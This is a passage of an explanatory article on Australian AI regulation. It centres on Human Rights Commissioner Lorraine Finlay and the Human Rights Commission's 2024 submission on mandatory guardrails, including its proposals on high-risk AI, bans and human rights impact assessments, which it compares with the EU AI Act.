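# Lorraine Finlay and the case for mandatory AI guardrails and an Australian AI Act

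## Lorraine Finlay, the Commission and the 2024 guardrails proposal

Lorraine Finlay was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 22 November 2021 to 21 November 2026. She led the work on technology at the Australian Human Rights Commission ("the Commission"), an independent statutory body that advises the federal government on rights and handles discrimination complaints. On 5 September 2024 the federal industry department published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI, which would be legal duties for the developers who build high-risk AI systems and the deployers who use them. High-risk AI means AI whose use could seriously harm people, groups or society. The Commission replied a month later. It supported the duties, asked the government to tie them to human rights, and wanted a single Australian AI Act to impose them.

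In its reply, the Commission cited the EU AI Act more than any other foreign law. This 2024 European Union regulation bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones. Parliament never enacted the Australian proposal. Australia still had no AI-specific law in March 2025, according to Digital Rights Watch's *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), and the Prime Minister announced a new framework in July 2026.

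### The office and its holder

Before becoming Human Rights Commissioner, Finlay taught criminal, constitutional and international human rights law at Murdoch University for more than a decade, worked as a state prosecutor in Western Australia, and held a post on human trafficking with Australia's mission to ASEAN, according to her official profile, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Commissioner*. SBS's *Who is Lorraine Finlay, Australia's new Human Rights Commissioner?* (2021) reported that Michaelia Cash, then Attorney-General, appointed her to protect "traditional rights and freedoms". Members of the LGBTIQ+ community feared that she would reverse years of advocacy. Watson (2026) recalled in *Dr Lorraine Finlay to leave Human Rights Commission* that critics also pointed to her writing on religious freedom and her connections to the Liberal Party.

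In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Lorraine Finlay commences term as Human Rights Commissioner*, Finlay put the restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic first on her agenda, then freedoms such as speech and religion, then trafficking and modern slavery. Her opening agenda did not include AI. She inherited the technology work from her predecessor, and the call for an AI Act developed during her term.

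The Human Rights Commissioner has little power beyond public advocacy. Under the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986, the Commissioner raises awareness of rights and freedoms and advocates for them, and each Commissioner chooses which areas to concentrate on. The Attorney-General's Department's *Policy and guidelines appointments to the Australian Human Rights Commission* explains that statute sets these functions. A Commissioner therefore cannot choose to take on a regulator's powers.

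The Commission as a whole has broader functions. Its entry in the Australian Government's official directory, *Australian Human Rights Commission*, lists complaints of discrimination and of rights breaches under federal laws, public inquiries, education programs, research, independent legal advice to courts, and advice and submissions to parliaments and governments. It does not list making rules for industry. The Commission can help a person who complains that a hiring tool discriminated against her, and it can recommend that Parliament regulate such tools, but it cannot write a binding standard for the companies that build them.

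Finlay served one term. A 2022 change to the law limits Commissioners to seven years in total, so a second appointment could have added two years at most. Watson reported her departure on 10 November 2026 and named no successor. The latest updates in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Media centre* at the start of December 2026 did not announce one either.

### Her statements and the Commission's

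Finlay and the Commission mostly agree on AI, but her views and the Commission's are separate. The Commission is a collegiate body of a President and seven Commissioners, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Our people*, and its submissions state the institution's position. Individual Commissioners can disagree with their colleagues. Finlay, for example, favoured an exemption from the Sex Discrimination Act for a lesbian group that wanted to exclude transgender people from its events, but the other Commissioners opposed it.

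Finlay set out her own position on AI in three newspaper articles. In the first, *Australia needs to be a world leader in ethical AI* (Finlay, 2023), she named two steps that could start immediately, but did not ask for an AI Act. The government could appoint an AI Safety Commissioner, and businesses could make effective use of human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a system may affect people's rights and how to prevent or remedy the harm.

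Two years later, in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business*, Finlay (2025) wrote that "we support an Australian AI Act", one that would impose guardrails on high-risk uses, prohibit the worst uses and require human oversight. The "we" is the Commission, and on this point the article restates its position. The commercial argument is more her own. She argued that trust is a competitive advantage, and cited Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which had disadvantaged women, as a case where ignoring rights harmed a firm. She emphasised the benefits to business because she was writing for a government roundtable on productivity. In the same month she warned that AI could entrench racism and sexism, according to The Guardian's *Use of AI could worsen racism and sexism in Australia* (2025).

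In the last of her three articles, *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future*, Finlay (2026) responded to the Prime Minister's July 2026 announcement, which promised an Office of AI inside his own department and a set of Australian Standards for AI. She welcomed the plan but objected that human rights were missing from it, and asked the government to make them a "central and express part" of its agenda. She did not call for an AI Act. It is unclear whether she had given up on one or left it out of a short piece for general readers.

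### Which rights Australian law protects

A human rights test for AI needs a body of rights to refer to, but Australia has no federal human rights act setting out people's rights in general. The Commission has proposed one, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights backed the idea in May 2024. When Hugh de Kretser became the Commission's President that July, he argued that such an Act would "give people the power to take action if their rights are breached" (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Hugh de Kretser commences Human Rights Commission President*).

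Federal law does protect against discrimination, mainly through the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, the Sex Discrimination Act 1984, the Disability Discrimination Act 1992 and the Age Discrimination Act 2004. These Acts apply to discrimination involving AI even though they do not specifically mention it. If an employer's software marks down women, as Amazon's did, a rejected applicant in Australia can complain under the Sex Discrimination Act, just as she could if a manager had marked her down.

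Outside discrimination, legal protection of human rights is patchy. Australia has accepted wider obligations in treaties, including the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. A treaty binds Australia towards other countries, but a person generally cannot rely on it in an Australian court until Parliament has written its terms into a statute. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges Australia to protect freedom of expression, but no federal Act makes it a right that a person can enforce. The Privacy Act 1988 partly protects privacy by regulating how organisations handle personal information, but it does not cover everything that the treaty right covers.

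So an AI law that referred only to "human rights" would leave companies and courts unsure which rights it covered. In *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), its reply to the proposals paper, the Australian Human Rights Commission therefore asked that any definition of high-risk AI refer expressly to both domestic human rights law and Australia's international obligations.

### From the 2021 report to the proposals paper

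The Commission's position on AI predates Finlay. Edward Santow, Human Rights Commissioner from August 2016 to 2021, ran a project on human rights and technology that produced a Final Report with 38 recommendations. The report's stated aim, in the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights & Technology Final Report*, was innovation that "holds true to our liberal democratic values", with strong human rights safeguards. The Commission has repeated two of the report's ideas in everything it has written on AI since. One was an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that the Commission now calls the AI Commissioner. The other was a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with serious effects on people until specific legislation was in place.

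Governments did little with the report. By the Commission's own count in 2024, they had left most of the 38 recommendations undone.

In July 2023 the Commission tried again, under Finlay, when the industry department consulted on a discussion paper about responsible AI. Its submission, *The need for human rights centred artificial intelligence*, repeated the case for the new office and raised facial recognition and biased hiring software. In May 2024 it wrote to a Senate committee on AI. That submission, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, advised the government to review existing law first, adapt what it could, and pass AI-specific legislation for any remaining gaps, provided that this did not cause needless duplication. This was a more guarded view of legislation than the Commission held by October, less than five months later, when it requested a single Act.

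In January 2024 the government published an interim response to the consultation, which reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. The government then set up a temporary expert group to advise on mandatory guardrails, and published the proposals paper in September.

### What the government proposed

The central finding of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) was that Australia's regulatory system is "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department based this on its consultations, where the overwhelming view was that voluntary compliance with Australia's AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. This is evidence of what respondents believed, which is weaker than proof that a particular law had failed.

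The department argued that consumer, privacy, anti-discrimination, competition and copyright law already apply to AI, but that Australia has few rules for how organisations develop and deploy it. Such rules already exist for gene technology and nuclear technology. The guardrails were meant to introduce them for AI, so that developers and deployers would act before anyone was harmed.

The department had an economic motive too. It wrote that low public trust was slowing AI adoption, and quoted an estimate that generative AI alone could add $45 billion to $115 billion to the economy. The estimate came from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, both interested parties. The department also wanted rules close enough to those of the European Union and other trading partners to spare Australian exporters extra work.

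The 2024 guardrails proposal sought public views on how to define high-risk AI, which duties to attach to it, and which legal form to use. It proposed principles for judging a system by its intended and foreseeable uses, with separate treatment for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which people can use for many purposes. It gave parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic management as examples of low-risk uses that the law should leave alone.

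The duties were the ten guardrails. As Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, summarised them for the law firm MinterEllison, an organisation with high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up clear accountability, governance and a strategy for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process that identifies and reduces risks;
3. protect its AI systems and govern the quality of their data;
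4. test models and systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene in a meaningful way;
6. tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give people whom the system affects a way to challenge outcomes;
8. be open with others in the AI supply chain, so that they can deal with risks;
9. keep records that allow third parties to assess compliance;
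10. carry out conformity assessments, which are checks to demonstrate that it meets the guardrails.

On legal form the department offered three options:

- **Option one, domain specific:** write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector.
- **Option two, framework:** pass one law with common definitions and measures, then amend existing laws to match it.
- **Option three, whole of economy:** pass a new AI Act that applies across all sectors, with an independent regulator to enforce it.

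The department did not commit to any of them. Ornelas and colleagues, reading the early responses in October 2024, thought a whole-of-economy law was possible but called the matter undecided.

### The Commission's eight recommendations

Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the Commission dated its submission the same day. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. The Commission answered all three of the department's questions in a brief submission of thirty numbered paragraphs.

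| No. | What the Commission recommended | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a risk-based, preventative approach centred on human rights | Defining high-risk AI |
| 2 | Classify high-risk AI by principles combined with non-exhaustive lists | Defining high-risk AI |
| 3 | Create an "unacceptable risk" category of prohibited uses | Bans |
| 4 | Amend guardrail two to include human rights expressly | Duties |
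| 5 | Amend guardrail seven so that people get understandable and accessible information | Duties |
| 6 | Choose option three and introduce an AI Act | Legal form |
| 7 | Give clear and accurate timelines for AI regulation | Timing |
| 8 | Establish the independent AI Commissioner proposed in 2021 | Oversight |

The fourth and fifth recommendations amend a scheme that the Commission otherwise found promising. The eighth proposes a much larger change. The department had in mind a regulator that would monitor and enforce compliance, but the Commission considered that role too narrow because businesses and agencies were adopting AI quickly, often without understanding the risks or the coming rules. The Commission's proposed AI Commissioner would also educate the public, advise organisations on compliance, and help existing regulators build their own expertise.

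The seventh reflects the Commission's impatience. The Commission had asked for legislation in 2021 and answered two further consultations from the same department, but there was still no date for a bill. It wanted guardrails urgently whichever legal option the government chose, and it did not want narrower reforms, such as the 2024 criminal law on sexual deepfakes, to wait for an AI Act.

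## Which uses of AI would be high-risk and which would be banned

The ten guardrails would bind only those who develop or deploy high-risk AI, so the law's reach would depend on how Parliament defined "high-risk". In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggested two categories. One was AI with known or foreseeable uses, which organisations would assess against six principles. The other was general-purpose AI, which the department included because nobody can foresee all its uses. The department also asked whether the government should ban any uses of AI.

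### The six principles

Each organisation would decide for itself whether its use of AI was high-risk. It would have to consider:

- (a) human rights, meaning "adverse impacts to an individual's rights recognised in Australian human rights law without justification", along with Australia's obligations under international human rights law;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
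- (c) legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance;
- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) harm to the economy, society, environment or rule of law across Australia;
- (f) how severe and how widespread any of these harms would be.

The words "without justification" would let an organisation defend some interference with rights. The department meant interference that pursues a legitimate objective, is suitable and necessary for it, and serves a public interest that outweighs the harm to the person. A health agency that uses AI to trace an infection through patient records intrudes on privacy, but could cite public health as its justification. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, objected in its submission that this wording implies every right can give way.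 No public interest justifies breaching absolute rights, which include freedom from torture and from slavery.

Principle (f) is meant to keep minor harms out of the law. In the department's workplace examples, software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to be high-risk, but a rostering system could be if it did not account for employees' caring duties and so made it hard for them to keep working.

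### Principles, a list or both

Alternatively, Parliament could list the high-risk uses in legislation, as the EU has done and as Canada proposed to do in a bill. A business could then look up its use instead of weighing six principles. The department worried that a list would also cover harmless tools that fall within a listed area.

The Human Technology Institute gave two examples of how a list can cover too much or too little. Listing "healthcare" would include an AI tool that manages a hospital's stationery. Leaving out supermarkets would exclude a system that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles and builds a database of their habits without permission.

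The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted high-risk uses to be identified by both principles and a list. It argued that principles can adapt as the technology changes, while a list helps businesses, developers and government agencies know which uses are high-risk. The list would be non-exhaustive, so a use it did not name could still be high-risk under the principles.

Several other respondents also favoured a mixture. The Law Society of New South Wales (2024), writing to the Law Council of Australia, the national lawyers' body, suggested non-exhaustive examples under each principle. The Australian Information Industry Association, the technology industry's main lobby group, also proposed a hybrid in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), but with a short list that the government would review regularly. However, the company directors'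 institute, AICD (2024), broadly preferred principles to an EU-style list, while the think tank Per Capita asked for a list of specific activities in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

Those who wanted a mixture disagreed about what listing should mean. The Commission would treat every listed use as high-risk. The Human Technology Institute would treat a listed setting as evidence of high risk that other factors could outweigh, so the hospital's stationery tool would not be classed as high-risk. The Commission's version gives more certainty, but it works only if Parliament drafts each entry narrowly or adds exemptions. The Commission did not propose any exemptions, and it described only one entry for the high-risk list, which covered decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal.

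### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for a job. An AI tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50. The tool learned from records of past hires, most of whom were young. A 55-year-old applicant is ranked 900th and receives a standard rejection.

Her right to compete for work on equal terms is at stake. The Commission traced that right to the employment provisions of four treaties on disability, discrimination against women, racial discrimination, and economic and social rights. In domestic law, she might complain under the Age Discrimination Act, and applicants whom the tool marked down for their sex, race or disability could use the corresponding Acts. The Fair Work Act 2009 offers another route.

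Under the principles alone, the tool is probably high-risk. It affects her rights (a), has a significant effect on her (c), and may disadvantage older people as a group (d). The department classed an automated CV scanner as high-risk where it determines whether someone is suitable for a job. The retailer could reply that its tool doesn't determine suitability, because a human recruiter chooses whom to hire. That reply is weak, since no human looked at the 900th application, but the retailer would be assessing its own argument.

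The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, saw the same difficulty in lending. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it asked how the principles would apply to an AI system that determines one significant part of a credit decision but not all of it.

A list that named recruitment could settle the argument, depending on its wording. The Commission suggested an entry for AI systems that "make hiring, promotional or dismissal related decisions", but the retailer could again say that its tool only ranks. An entry for AI "used in recruitment" would be harder to dispute.

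The Commission also listed employment because opaque systems make discrimination almost impossible to prove. The rejected applicant has to link her rejection to her age, but she does not know what the tool measured, how much weight it gave each factor, or how it ranked younger people with similar experience. The recruiter may not know either. The Commission warned that this could impose "an unattainable burden of proof" on people seeking a remedy under discrimination or employment law. Classifying the tool as high-risk would bring in duties to test the system, keep records and inform the people it affects, though it would not prove her case.

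### The EU's list and its exemptions

Article 6 of the EU AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers specific uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. ASIC thought the annex gave clearer guidance than the Australian principles because it identifies particular AI systems in credit and insurance.

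Article 6 also deals with the stationery problem. It exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, and the department set out the four situations in which this can apply. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
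- do preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

Calling its ranking "preparatory" would not exempt the retailer's tool under the EU Act. The Act's employment entry covers recruitment, and a listed system that profiles individuals, for example by predicting their work performance or reliability, is always high-risk. A tool that scores applicants on how well they are likely to perform would therefore be high-risk in Europe even if a recruiter made the final choice. Software that only sorted applications by date would probably qualify for the exemption. The Act's specific entries, exemptions and profiling rule are more developed than anything in the Commission's submission, and they would settle the hiring example more firmly than the Australian principles would.

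None of these high-risk rules applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Australia therefore cannot yet learn from Europe how well the list works in practice. The European Commission did review Annex III in May 2026 and found no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

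### The objection that the principles are too vague

The Australian Information Industry Association called the principles too ambiguous to serve as a legal threshold. It could not tell whether a use became high-risk by meeting one principle, several or all. It argued that if one was enough, the broad principles on human rights and on harm to society would cover uses with little risk. The department had written that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", which leaves unclear whether a serious problem under one is enough.

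ASIC supported mandatory guardrails but found it unclear how to apply the principles. It saw no objective criteria for when a risk to rights or safety becomes high. Principle (e) was also a problem because a single organisation may be unable to judge how its AI system affects the whole economy. If many investment firms use similar models, each firm may reasonably consider its own system low-risk, yet the systems could all sell at once and destabilise the market.

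The Human Technology Institute, which gave the fullest reply, argued that human rights law would make the test more precise, because courts and other authorities have spent decades defining what counts as a breach of privacy, equality or the right to health. It proposed that the AI law adopt the definition of human rights in the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, which Parliament already uses to check bills. It also wanted a regulator or other independent body to review an organisation's assessment on request, so businesses could get a firm answer.

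This reply deals with half of the objection. A reference to the 2011 Act would specify which rights count, more exactly than the mention of domestic and international law that the Commission requested, but not how large a risk must be to count as high. The institute conceded that even conscientious organisations would make mistakes, because weighing the factors takes judgment. The Commission's approach adds some uncertainty, because it wanted the test to be expansive and to follow human rights as they evolve. It gave the recently recognised right to a healthy environment as an example.

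Industry's remedy also has a drawback. The association wanted to reserve the high-risk label for a "clear and imminent threat of harm", with the emphasis on health and safety. The 55-year-old applicant faces no such threat, so the ranking tool could fall outside the law altogether unless the list named recruitment, which was not among the association's examples. The Law Society's suggestion of listing examples under each principle would give businesses more certainty without raising the threshold that far. The Law Council of Australia, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), stressed flexibility and saw merit in confining AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose uses until there was more evidence.

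Defence and national security uses might fall outside the test however it is worded, because the department proposed to treat them separately, as the EU and the United States do. The institute opposed any blanket exemption and preferred to have an independent body consider requests case by case. The Commission did not comment on this.

### Facial recognition

The Commission asked for a category of "unacceptable risk" and proposed three candidates. The first, facial recognition, is an odd fit because the Commission did not want to ban it permanently. It repeated its 2021 call for a moratorium on using facial recognition in decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on people, or where the risk to human rights is high, until Parliament passed a specific law. The Commission supported in principle a model for that law, drafted by the Human Technology Institute, that treats some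 uses of facial recognition as unacceptable and permits others with safeguards. The two bodies are not independent on this, because Edward Santow, Finlay's predecessor, co-directs the institute.

Unlocking a phone with one's face would remain lawful. It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover shops. The department reported that many well-known national retailers were trialling or using facial recognition against theft and anti-social behaviour. When a shop turns a customer away because a camera wrongly matched her to a list of suspected thieves, the moratorium would apply only if her exclusion was significant enough or the risk to her rights high enough.

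Article 5 of the EU Act, which contains the bans, has no general prohibition on facial recognition. As the Law Society of New South Wales summarised the original text, it bans:

- untargeted scraping of images from the web to build facial recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or religion;
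- live remote identification of people in public places for law enforcement, except in narrow cases such as a search for an abducted person.

The shop's cameras would probably fall outside all four bans. A police search of old footage probably would too, because the last ban covers only live or near-live identification. The Commission's moratorium would therefore go further than Article 5, but only for a limited time.

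Australian privacy law already applies to some of these uses. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI had breached it by scraping people's biometric information from the web without consent to train its facial recognition tool, a practice the EU explicitly bans. The Human Technology Institute recounted that the Commissioner also held the Australian Federal Police responsible for its own use of the tool.

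### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic but false sexual image, video or recording of a real person. The department cited a count of almost 150,000 new pornographic deepfake videos on the 40 most used sites in the first nine months of 2023, more than in all earlier years combined. The overwhelming majority of victims are women and girls.

In 2024 Parliament passed the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act, which the Commission said made it a crime to create or transmit such material. The Commission wanted an AI Act to match it by listing sexual deepfakes as an unacceptable risk, but did not explain what the listing would add. The most useful addition would be a rule for the companies that supply the tools, since criminal offences of this kind target the individuals who misuse them.

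The EU Act contained no such ban in October 2024, so on this point the Commission was asking for more than European law provided. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's timeline, these bans were due to apply from 2 December 2026.

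Under the new text, a company may not market a system designed to make such material, or a general image generator that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse these requests. A user breaks the rule only by making the material on purpose. The ban does not cover cartoonish images or depictions of adults who consented to them. An Australian ban would need similar limits. The Commission's short description does not mention consent, so, read literally, it would cover a deepfake that the person depicted had agreed to.

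### Social scoring

Finally, the Commission asked Australia to follow the EU in banning the use of mass surveillance to score people on their personal, financial and political conduct. It compared this practice to China's social credit system and argued that such scores invade privacy, discourage free expression and leave people unable to dispute decisions based on the data.

Article 5 is narrower than the Commission's summary of it. In its submission, the Commission describes Article 5 as banning any AI system that exploits vulnerable groups, and AI that evaluates people on their social behaviour or personality. As the Law Society's summary shows, both bans have conditions. Exploiting a vulnerability is banned only if it materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Scoring people is banned only if it leads to unfavourable treatment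 that is disproportionate or that occurs in a setting unrelated to where the data was collected.

A holiday rental site might score guests on their behaviour in earlier rentals and refuse those who caused serious damage. The Commission's summary would seem to cover this, but the EU ban probably would not, because the data and the decision both concern rentals and the refusal is proportionate. The ban could apply if the site used information from other parts of a guest's life. The Human Technology Institute cited an investigation by the consumer group CHOICE, which found that an Airbnb algorithm was removing people it classified as sex workers, without explanation or review.

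Of the Commission's three candidates for a ban, social scoring has the widest support. The Australian Information Industry Association included social scoring that determines access to services on its "blacklist", although it described the entries as high-risk uses, not bans. The list does not include facial recognition in general or sexual deepfakes.

The Commission did not say how the government should update a list of bans. The Law Society suggested putting bans in subordinate legislation, which a government can change more quickly than an Act. It also warned that terms such as "untargeted" and "emotion recognition" need tight definitions. The institute would let a minister prohibit a technology that unjustifiably restricts human rights. Either method would be faster than the EU's, which required an amending regulation to ban sexual deepfakes.

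### General-purpose AI

In the proposals paper, the department asked whether the six principles could capture general-purpose AI, whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model, and how else to identify the high-risk ones. One possible marker of high risk was the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The department favoured applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, because by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

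ASIC agreed because it thought the principles, which depend on a known use in a known setting, would not work. The Australian Information Industry Association disagreed, arguing that a blanket rule would burden low-risk uses such as customer service chatbots and small language models. It also criticised the EU's use of a computing threshold, saying a model's size is not the same as its danger. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a view. The EU takes a middle course, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and more for those that pose "systemic risk". Those duties have applied since August 2025, well ahead of the EU's high-risk rules.

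The Commission's 2024 submission does not address any of the three questions. If the retailer in the Commission's main example ranked the 2,000 applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of specialised software, the retailer's use would still be high-risk under the Commission's list. Whether the company that built the chatbot would also have duties depends on the answers to those three questions.

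## What developers and deployers would have to do about human rights

In the proposals paper, human rights are a factor in deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk, but none of the ten guardrails requires the system to comply with human rights. The Australian Human Rights Commission called this "concerning" and asked for changes to guardrails two (risk management) and seven (challenging outcomes).

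### Justifying a limit on someone's rights

Guardrail two already covered effects on "people, community groups and society". The Commission wanted it to mention human rights as well. If a product might limit people's rights, its developer and deployer would also have to justify the limit, for example by showing that the public interest outweighs the harm.

The Commission objected that no guardrail required compliance with human rights, but its formal recommendation was only to "expressly include human rights considerations". The duty to justify limiting a right appears only in the supporting text. If Parliament enacted the recommendation alone, a bank could record that its lending model intrudes on customers' privacy and keep using it unchanged.

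A duty to justify would demand more. Human rights law usually asks four questions about a limit on a right:

- Does it have a basis in law?
- Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
- Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work?
- Is the benefit in proportion to the harm?

Suppose a bank wants to use postcodes in a model that decides home loans. Avoiding loans that customers cannot repay is a legitimate aim. The bank would find it harder to show that using postcodes is necessary, because a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity, and the bank may be able to predict defaults nearly as well from income and repayment history.

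The Commission's example of weighing the public interest against the harm covers only proportionality. The department's definition of high-risk AI already contains a fuller test that includes necessity, and Parliament could use the same wording in guardrail two.

It is less clear that a company can apply a test designed for states. A government needs legal authority to act, but a company can buy software without a statute that permits it, so asking about a legal basis is of little use. A bank is also poorly placed to judge whether its own commercial aims serve the public. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool* (2023), a guide for banks, says that human rights treaties do not bind businesses directly. It relies on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that gives businesses a responsibility to respect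 rights.

Companies can answer the questions about necessity and proportionality because they know what data a model uses, how much accuracy it would lose without that data, and who its errors hurt. Someone independent would have to check the answers. According to the Commission's 2021 Final Report, a Dutch court did this in 2020 for a government system that assessed the risk of welfare fraud, and found that the system breached the right to private and family life. The court could apply the European Convention on Human Rights, but Australian courts have no general federal equivalent, so the AI law would need to say who reviews a company's justification.

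### The Commission's case for impact assessments

The term "human rights impact assessment" never appears in the 2024 submission, although the Commission had promoted these assessments since 2021. The assessments would provide a definite procedure for meeting the duty in guardrail two.

In the Final Report, the Commission wanted assessments to be compulsory for government and voluntary for companies. A federal agency would have to complete one before using AI to make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or a welfare payment. The same rule would apply to anyone who made such decisions on the government's behalf. The agency would consult the public, especially the people most likely to be affected, and examine whether the system:

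- complies with Australia's international human rights obligations;
- automates any part of a decision that calls for discretion;
- allows human decision makers to review the results properly;
- has a basis in legislation that also governs its use.

The agency could go ahead only if it was confident enough that the system would not breach human rights. An assessment could therefore stop a project, which the 2024 amendment does not clearly provide for. A few respondents called public consultation impractical or unnecessary because of the cost and time. Others suggested a cost-benefit analysis, but most preferred an assessment focused on human rights, and the Commission agreed.

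For companies, the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed that an independent body develop an assessment tool and that the government keep a public register of completed assessments. In July 2023 the Commission appeared to go further, suggesting that the government could increase public trust by requiring organisations that develop and train AI products to conduct assessments. But the formal recommendation that followed covered only government departments and agencies, so the Commission never settled whether private developers should have this duty.

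Federal staff now have an AI impact assessment tool, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) has published practical advice on using it, but the Commission asked for legislation.

### The banking tool

The Commission published its guide for banks in September 2023, with National Australia Bank (NAB) as its partner. Finlay wrote in the foreword that careless use of AI could seriously harm both customers and the industry. The Australian Human Rights Commission set out 43 questions in four stages:

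1. **Pre-screening.** The bank checks whether AI is a material factor in a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Automatic refusal of a credit application qualifies. A simple chatbot that links to help pages may not.
2. **Identifying impacts.** The bank examines the system's purpose, data, design and testing, including whether a simpler model would do the job.
3. **Reducing impacts.** The bank tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce any harm it cannot avoid, and finally to remedy what remains. It also considers human oversight and whether it can give reasons.
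4. **Access to remedy.** The bank identifies who is responsible for the system and how customers can complain or go to an outside body.

In the home loan example, the questions would lead the bank to check whether its past decisions were prejudiced against women, whether postcodes reveal ethnicity, and whether the data includes enough people from smaller groups. The questions would not define fairness. The bank might try to approve the same proportion of men and women, or to make its approvals equally reliable for both. The Commission warned that a model can rarely satisfy several such measures at once, so the bank has to choose between them and explain its choice.

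The tool is voluntary, and using it does not protect a bank from liability. It mainly covers discrimination and equal treatment, and leaves most privacy questions to separate assessments. Its standard for consulting outsiders is also less demanding than the one in the 2021 proposal for government. Banks should involve affected people "where practicable", and commercial confidentiality may limit what they share.

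### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU requires some deployers to complete a similar exercise, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Developers do not have to complete an assessment, and AI used in critical infrastructure is exempt. Most private employers are not covered either, so a retailer that ranks job applicants with AI would not need an assessment, even though the EU classes its tool as high-risk.

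Before it first uses the system, the deployer must set out:

- how the system fits into its work;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints.

The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems on the market, of the results, but does not need its approval. A deployer may be exempt from notifying the authority if the authority has allowed urgent use of a system for exceptional reasons such as public security. Deployers can rely on an earlier assessment for a similar use, but must update any information that has changed. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so deployers will not have these duties until December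 2027.

A European bank that scores borrowers will therefore have to assess the impact on fundamental rights, while an Australian bank can choose whether to do so. The Commission's amendment to guardrail two would apply to every developer and deployer of high-risk AI, including the retailer. It is broader than Article 27 but much less specific, since the Commission did not list what an organisation must record or whom it must notify. Parliament could easily combine the two by keeping the Commission's scope and adopting the EU's list.

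### Whether assessments change decisions

There is little evidence yet on whether an assessment would lead an organisation to drop a profitable system. Article 27 does not yet apply, so it has produced no results. The Commission's 2021 case relied mainly on expert advice, support from respondents and comparisons with privacy assessments, which show only that assessments are a familiar and popular idea.

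NAB, the Commission's partner on the banking tool, hoped the questions would "assist the conversation" and not become "another compliance check box". It already reviewed its AI projects for ethical problems, and said the intention was not to add another assessment. Some respondents to the Commission's 2021 project argued that assessments protect rights only within a strong regulatory framework.

A British case in the Final Report supports these requirements. The UK Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applicants by risk, and people from certain countries faced more scrutiny and longer waits as a result. The department's own checks had not stopped this, but it abandoned the tool under threat of a court ruling after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants took legal action.

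Canadian federal departments must assess an automated decision system before they use it, and the rating determines which safeguards apply. If the likely impact is high or very high, a human must make the final decision. This approach seems more promising than a questionnaire alone, because a department must act on an unfavourable result.

### Information that people can understand

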